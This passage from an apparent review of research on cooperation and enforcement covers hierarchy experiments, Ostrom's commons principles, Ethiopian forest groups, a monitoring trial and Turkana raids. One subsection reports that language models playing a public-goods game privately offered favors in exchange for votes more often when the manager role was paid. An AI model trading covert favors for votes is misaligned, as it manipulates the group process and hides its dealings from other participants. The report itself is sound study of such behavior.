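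This shows that how people earn their rank matters, but it does not show that unequal shares are harmless. Every condition had ranks, so the closest thing to a game without them was a match between two players of the same rank. These pairs cooperated more than unequal pairs did in the groups with random ranks and, to a lesser extent, in those with ranks based on group earnings.

*On the interplay of hierarchies, conflicts, and cooperation* reports a later online experiment in which Antonioni and Sánchez let players contribute to a joint effort and get into conflicts with each other. The outcome of each conflict changed the players' ranks. High-ranking players mostly cooperated and used conflicts to punish those who didn't, and as a result stable hierarchies with high levels of cooperation could develop. The theoretical paper *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*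 likewise suggests that cooperation and hierarchy can coexist if ranks change with the outcome of fights, whereas ranks in Cronin's experiment were fixed.

Cronin and colleagues based their experiment on research with other primates, in which steep hierarchies seemed to discourage cooperation. But *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies* reports that despotism can encourage cooperation between two individuals.

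### Language models as members and managers

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, ran a public-goods game with large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, in place of people. The models played in groups of five with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, and in some groups a manager could fine or reward the others. The six models tested in June 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3, had already been superseded. In groups made up only of Grok, the share of decisions in which a model contributed anything rose from 16 percent without a manager to 100 percent with one. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, and messages alone raised Grok's figure to 95 percent in another test. In mixed groups that could all communicate, which allow a fairer comparison, removing the manager lowered cooperation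 by 9 to 19.5 percentage points if the group included Qwen, the least cooperative model, and hardly at all if it didn't.

Paying the manager 5 tokens a round raised the number of models that privately offered favors in exchange for votes from two of six to five. Single-model groups never replaced their first elected manager. Mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48 elections, and their managers usually stayed because the other candidates split the opposing vote. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup only five times and didn't estimate how much the results varied, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

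## What shared forests and other real commons show

Nearly all the enforcers and free riders described so far were strangers who met in a laboratory or online, usually for an hour or two. People who share a forest or an irrigation canal have often known each other all their lives and expect their children to use it after them. They also face problems that experimenters leave out, such as a group leader who sells the group's timber to a trader at night.

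### Ostrom's design principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom objected that policy advisers who had read Hardin kept recommending either state control or private ownership. Some communities had looked after shared pastures, forests and canals for centuries without relying on either. She compared a little over a dozen cases, including several that had failed, and drew up eight "design principles" that the long-lasting ones shared. Four of them bear on who should enforce contributions:

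- The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties are graduated. A first offender pays little, and repeated or serious offenses cost more.
- Most of the people who have to follow the rules can take part in changing them.
- The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.

Ostrom thought most users would follow the rules as long as most others did, much like conditional cooperators. Graduated penalties suit such users. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that cheats get caught, while a heavy fine for one lapse could turn someone against the whole arrangement. A purely selfish player is different, and in the running example a fine below 14 tokens doesn't deter one. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught a neighbor breaking the rules of the common land simply demanded cash and sake. Worse offenders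 could lose their tools and horse, and eventually their place in the village. In *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*, Janssen likewise concludes from forty years of case studies and experiments that a theory of purely selfish users can't explain what researchers have observed.

One of Ostrom's oldest cases is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. In 1483 its residents signed an agreement on the use of their summer pasture, and outsiders who bought land in the village gained no right to the commons. A rule from 1517 allowed each household only as many cows on the pasture as it could feed through the winter with the hay it stored. The rule was easy to check because the villagers counted the cows as they went up to the pasture, to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. A local official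 fined anyone who sent too many and kept half of the fine. The cattle owners met every year to discuss the rules and elect officers.

Törbel's official was a kind of central enforcer, but he kept half of every fine, so the village didn't have to rely on his anger or public spirit to catch offenders. This also gave him a reason to invent offenses, though a public count of cows probably made that difficult.

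Ostrom derived her principles from cases whose outcomes she already knew, so they needed testing on other cases. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies and concluded that the evidence supported the principles well. They suggested splitting three of the principles, for instance by separating monitoring of the users from monitoring of the resource. But case studies have trouble showing what causes what, because a guard may help keep a forest healthy, but a village also has more reason to keep a guard if its forest is healthy.

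Randomized trials avoid this problem. In 2021 Tara Slough and colleagues reported on six of them, in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The trials introduced community monitoring of forests or water in 400 communities and compared these with 347 others. Most of the 400 took up regular monitoring, and on average people used the resource slightly less. Monitoring by users therefore seems to help a little even when outsiders suggest it.

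### The forest groups of Adaba-Dodola

Researchers have examined all three answers to free riding in the Adaba-Dodola forest in Ethiopia's Bale Mountains. Cattle were eating the young trees, and the forest was shrinking by 3 percent a year. The regional government, with German support, gave groups of up to 30 members formal rights to blocks of forest. Members can graze cattle and cut some wood, and in return they must preserve the forest and keep outsiders away. Officials periodically count the young trees and charge a higher rent to groups that have fewer. The whole group pays this rent, so a member whose cows eat the saplings pays only a small part of the increase.

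The groups have to deal with such members themselves. *Internal versus top-down monitoring in community resource management* (Kahsay and Bulte, 2021) reports that leaders punish people who graze or cut too much, mostly with fines, confiscation or a smaller share of the group's benefits. They also punish failing to help with patrols as an ordinary offense, whereas people in experiments rarely punish those who leave enforcement to others.

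Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 of the groups. They had 679 members play a public-goods game once, in pairs, and state how much they would give for each amount their partner might give. About a third were conditional cooperators, but the share varied widely between groups. Groups had about 7 percent more young trees per hectare for every extra 10 percentage points in their share of conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators also spent roughly 50 percent more time on patrol than free riders.

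This is evidence that choices in the game reflect how people behave outside it. *Cooperative behavior and common pool resources* reports that in Nepal, too, forest users who gave more in a public-goods game were more likely to say they had recently planted trees in the community forest. But nobody assigned conditional cooperators to the Ethiopian groups at random, and living in a well-run group may make people more willing to match what others give. Patrolling is also part of enforcement, so the result doesn't show that reciprocity can protect a forest without penalties.

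### Rules and the people who enforce them

In *The Interdependence of Rules and Civic Values in Commons Management*, Rustagi later examined 51 groups and their written grazing rules, and concluded that conditional cooperation does little by itself. Just under half of the groups ban cattle from the forest for part of the year, usually two to five months, and the others allow grazing all year. Neither conditional cooperation nor a ban was associated with more young trees without the other. The effect attributed to conditional cooperation in earlier studies may therefore depend on rules.

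In a later version, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*, an increase of one standard deviation in the term that combines rules and conditional cooperation was associated with 24 more young trees per hectare, against an average of 67. If anything, groups with rules but little conditional cooperation had fewer trees than groups with neither.

Patrols probably explain much of this. A rule gives someone who wants to protect the saplings agreed grounds for complaint when a neighbor's cows eat them, but the neighbor has little to fear if nobody is willing to patrol. Conditional cooperators in groups with a ban spent twice as much time on patrol as those in groups without one. They were also nearly certain that offenders would face punishment, and they expected other people to give more in the experiment.

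Groups with both rules and conditional cooperators might also differ from the rest in some way that Rustagi didn't measure. To check, he compared young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, with young conifers, which they avoid. If these groups were simply better at managing forests, their young conifers should have done better too. He found no such difference in conifers, and the largest difference was in *Hagenia abyssinica*, a broadleaf tree that cattle particularly like. He also found the pattern when he compared neighboring groups.

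This is a good test, but a group with fewer cattle or better pasture elsewhere would also have more young *Hagenia* but not more conifers. Location could also matter. Rustagi (2024) found that people who live closer to markets have stronger civic values and more rules. The forest estimates account for distance to markets, but they are still correlations.

### What the leaders are like

Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015), in *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups*, ran an experiment in which the real leaders of these groups could punish members without being players themselves. The leaders all faced the same situation, but some tried to make earnings more equal and raise the group's total, while others punished indiscriminately. Groups whose leaders cared about equality and efficiency had relatively healthy forests, and groups with indiscriminate punishers had relatively poor ones. Indiscriminate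 fines hit contributors too, so they have the same drawback as antisocial punishment in the laboratory.

The experiment shows how leaders differ when circumstances are the same, but it can't show that these differences caused the state of the forests. For example, watching neighbors strip a forest for years may have made a leader angry with everyone.

### Officials or members as watchdogs

Leaders can also take too much for themselves. By 2014 the forest had largely stopped shrinking, but ordinary members had gained little, and a study for the state forest enterprise found unclear finances and unfair sharing. Kahsay and Bulte worked with the enterprise to test three remedies, dividing all 132 groups at random between these and a control group:

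- **Monitoring by members.** Each group elected three members to inspect the forest and the accounts. After about six months, the whole group voted in secret to praise the leader, issue a warning or choose a new leader.
- **Monitoring by officials, with penalties.** Officials carried out the inspection, and the enterprise's management chose between the same three outcomes.
- **Monitoring by officials, with rewards.** Management honored the three best leaders at a ceremony and gave each a solar panel worth 60 dollars.

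The researchers interviewed about 1,200 members before the trial and again about 16 months after it began. The table shows, in Ethiopian birr, how much more annual household income and consumption rose than in the control groups. Only the figures for officials with penalties were statistically significant.

| Who monitored | Leaders replaced | Total income | Forest income | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
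| Nobody new (control) | 1 of 34 | – | – | – |
| Members | 6 of 33 | –3,600 | +400 | 0 |
| Officials, with penalties | 9 of 33 | +9,700 | +5,300 | +6,700 |
| Officials, with rewards | 2 of 32 | –6,000 | +600 | –1,200 |

The gains under officials with penalties are very large relative to control households' average income of about 17,400 birr. Kahsay and Bulte put the gain in forest income at 15 to 20 dollars a month per household. For a group of 27 households, that is about 5,000 to 6,500 dollars a year, or the price of 400 to 540 logs. Kahsay and Bulte had heard of leaders secretly selling timber on about that scale, and think the officials redirected this money to ordinary members.

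That may be right, but leaders had reported earning only about 14,700 birr a year more than other members, while the combined gain in forest income was about 144,000 birr per group. Either the leaders had hidden most of what they took, or some of the gain came from elsewhere, possibly from heavier harvesting. Officials watched for overharvesting, and members in these groups rated their forest's condition higher. But the enterprise hadn't finished its new tree count, so the trial can't show whether heavier harvesting produced part of the gain.

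Official monitoring with penalties also made consumption more equal across households. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every household consumes the same amount and 1 if one household consumes everything, fell by 0.15 more than in the control groups. The evidence is weaker for forest income, which leaders could divert most easily. The groups with official monitoring and penalties happened to start with a more unequal division of forest income. When Kahsay and Bulte adjusted for starting levels differently, the estimated effect shrank from 0.14 to 0.03, and an effect of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

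The threat of dismissal probably produced the gains by making existing leaders behave better, rather than by bringing in better ones. Members rated leaders who had kept their jobs at 4.0 out of 5 and the replacements at only 3.2. The one-time rewards offered much less of an incentive, since only three of 32 leaders could win and the prizes had gone out some ten months before the final interviews.

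### Why members often didn't bother

The members' committees had real power, and six groups used it to remove their leader. But committee members spent no more time monitoring the forest than ordinary members did, about 99 days a year compared with 109.

In groups that got at least 30 percent of their income from the forest, however, monitoring by members raised consumption by about 8,700 birr. All six dismissals happened in the more forest-dependent groups, and their committee members spent an extra 49 days a year monitoring. Officials who could impose penalties helped most in groups that depended less on the forest, whose members had less reason to do the job themselves. Officials also helped more where a leader had held power for a long time, or where many members were women, who rarely challenge leaders there.

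This fits the theory that people will contribute to enforcement when they benefit enough from it, but it is weaker evidence than the overall comparison because Kahsay and Bulte could assign monitors at random but not dependence on the forest. Also, only 35 groups passed the 30 percent mark, or about nine for each arm of the trial. Ward, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation and the management of local common resources in remote rural communities*, write that local management is widely recognized as sometimes working better than government control in such places. The Ethiopian results suggest that this advantage depends on how much the resource matters to the people who manage it.

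Of the Ethiopian studies, only the trial supports causal claims about its average results, because it assigned types of monitoring to groups at random. Its findings of no effect are less conclusive, since Kahsay and Bulte acknowledge that they could have missed moderate effects on income. An earlier trial in Indonesia supports a similar conclusion, though. In 2007 the economist Benjamin Olken reported that government audits reduced missing spending on village road projects by about 30 percent, while greater participation by villagers had little effect on average.

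This gives only limited support to Hobbes's followers. The trial compared ways of supervising leaders, and all the groups kept their own rules and patrols. Groups that lost a leader elected a new one. Officials also trained the members' committees and attended the meetings where members voted. The trial was too short to show whether officials who can dismiss a leader would eventually take bribes from leaders who want to stay.

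### Guala's objection

Members of the Ethiopian groups patrol the forests, but leaders impose the penalties on behalf of the group. This is very different from experiments in which each player decides alone whether to pay to punish someone. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, argues that such costly individual punishment may do little to sustain cooperation outside the laboratory.

Guala distinguishes two ways to read the experiments. He accepts the narrow reading, that they measure how people feel about free riders by showing how much they will pay to act on those feelings. The wide reading is that the experiments reproduce what keeps people cooperating in real life, and he thinks that claim needs evidence from real life. Taking the same game to a village of hunter-gatherers isn't enough. The players are more representative of small societies than students are, but they still have to choose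 from the few options the experimenter gives them. At home they could gossip, move away or stop sharing food.

Guala checked the sources that advocates of strong reciprocity cite for small societies and found laboratory experiments, evolutionary models and ethnographic surveys that did not support their account. He accepts that sanctions help to maintain order in such societies, but argues that they may place very little burden on the people who impose them. He thinks studies of historical commons suggest that lasting institutions coordinate punishment and reduce this burden. In Törbel, for example, the official made a profit on each fine.

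Guala rejects one popular argument for his own position, that people punish in experiments only because they mistake a short game for a lifelong relationship. He points out that people still punish after 50 rounds and that they behave differently when they know they will meet again.

Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replies that the field evidence is hard to interpret and that concern for others probably plays a role there too. The Ethiopian patrols illustrate the difficulty. A hundred days a year is a lot of time, even if a patrol takes up only part of each day. But someone who patrols also protects their own share of the forest and avoids a penalty for staying at home, so we can't tell from the time they spend whether patrolling leaves them worse off overall.

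### Turkana warriors

*Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) offers the strongest counterexample. It covers 88 recent raids by the Turkana, the Kenyan herders who disapprove of warriors who let a coward go unpunished. A raiding party has several hundred men, most of whom are neither relatives nor everyday companions. Each risks his life, while the benefits go to the Turkana as a whole. A man who hangs back or deserts can still share in those benefits, so a raid is a public-goods game with very high stakes.

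Some men do desert or act like cowards, and the community may beat or fine them. According to an Arizona State University introduction to the Turkana, fear of punishment encourages men to join raids. Mathew and Boyd conclude that punishment helps sustain cooperation among people who barely know each other, without a central authority. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the view that punishment is unimportant in small-scale societies.

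The evidence comes from what men remembered and were willing to report. According to the paper's supporting information, the researchers did nine and a half months of fieldwork between 2008 and 2010, and recruited herders in a border town because the surrounding settlements were too dangerous. They could not vary the punishment to see whether fewer men would fight without it. Warriors may also fight for cattle, for admiration or to protect their families.

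The Turkana also punish differently from students in a laboratory, because a group of men beats the offender and no one has to face him alone. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* discusses them in connection with arrangements between informal third-party punishment and a publicly funded police force, in which people organize punishment but share little of its cost through a common fund. The Turkana are good evidence that people can enforce cooperation without a ruler, but their coordinated beatings are closer to what Guala expected than to the punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, where each student decided alone whether to punish.
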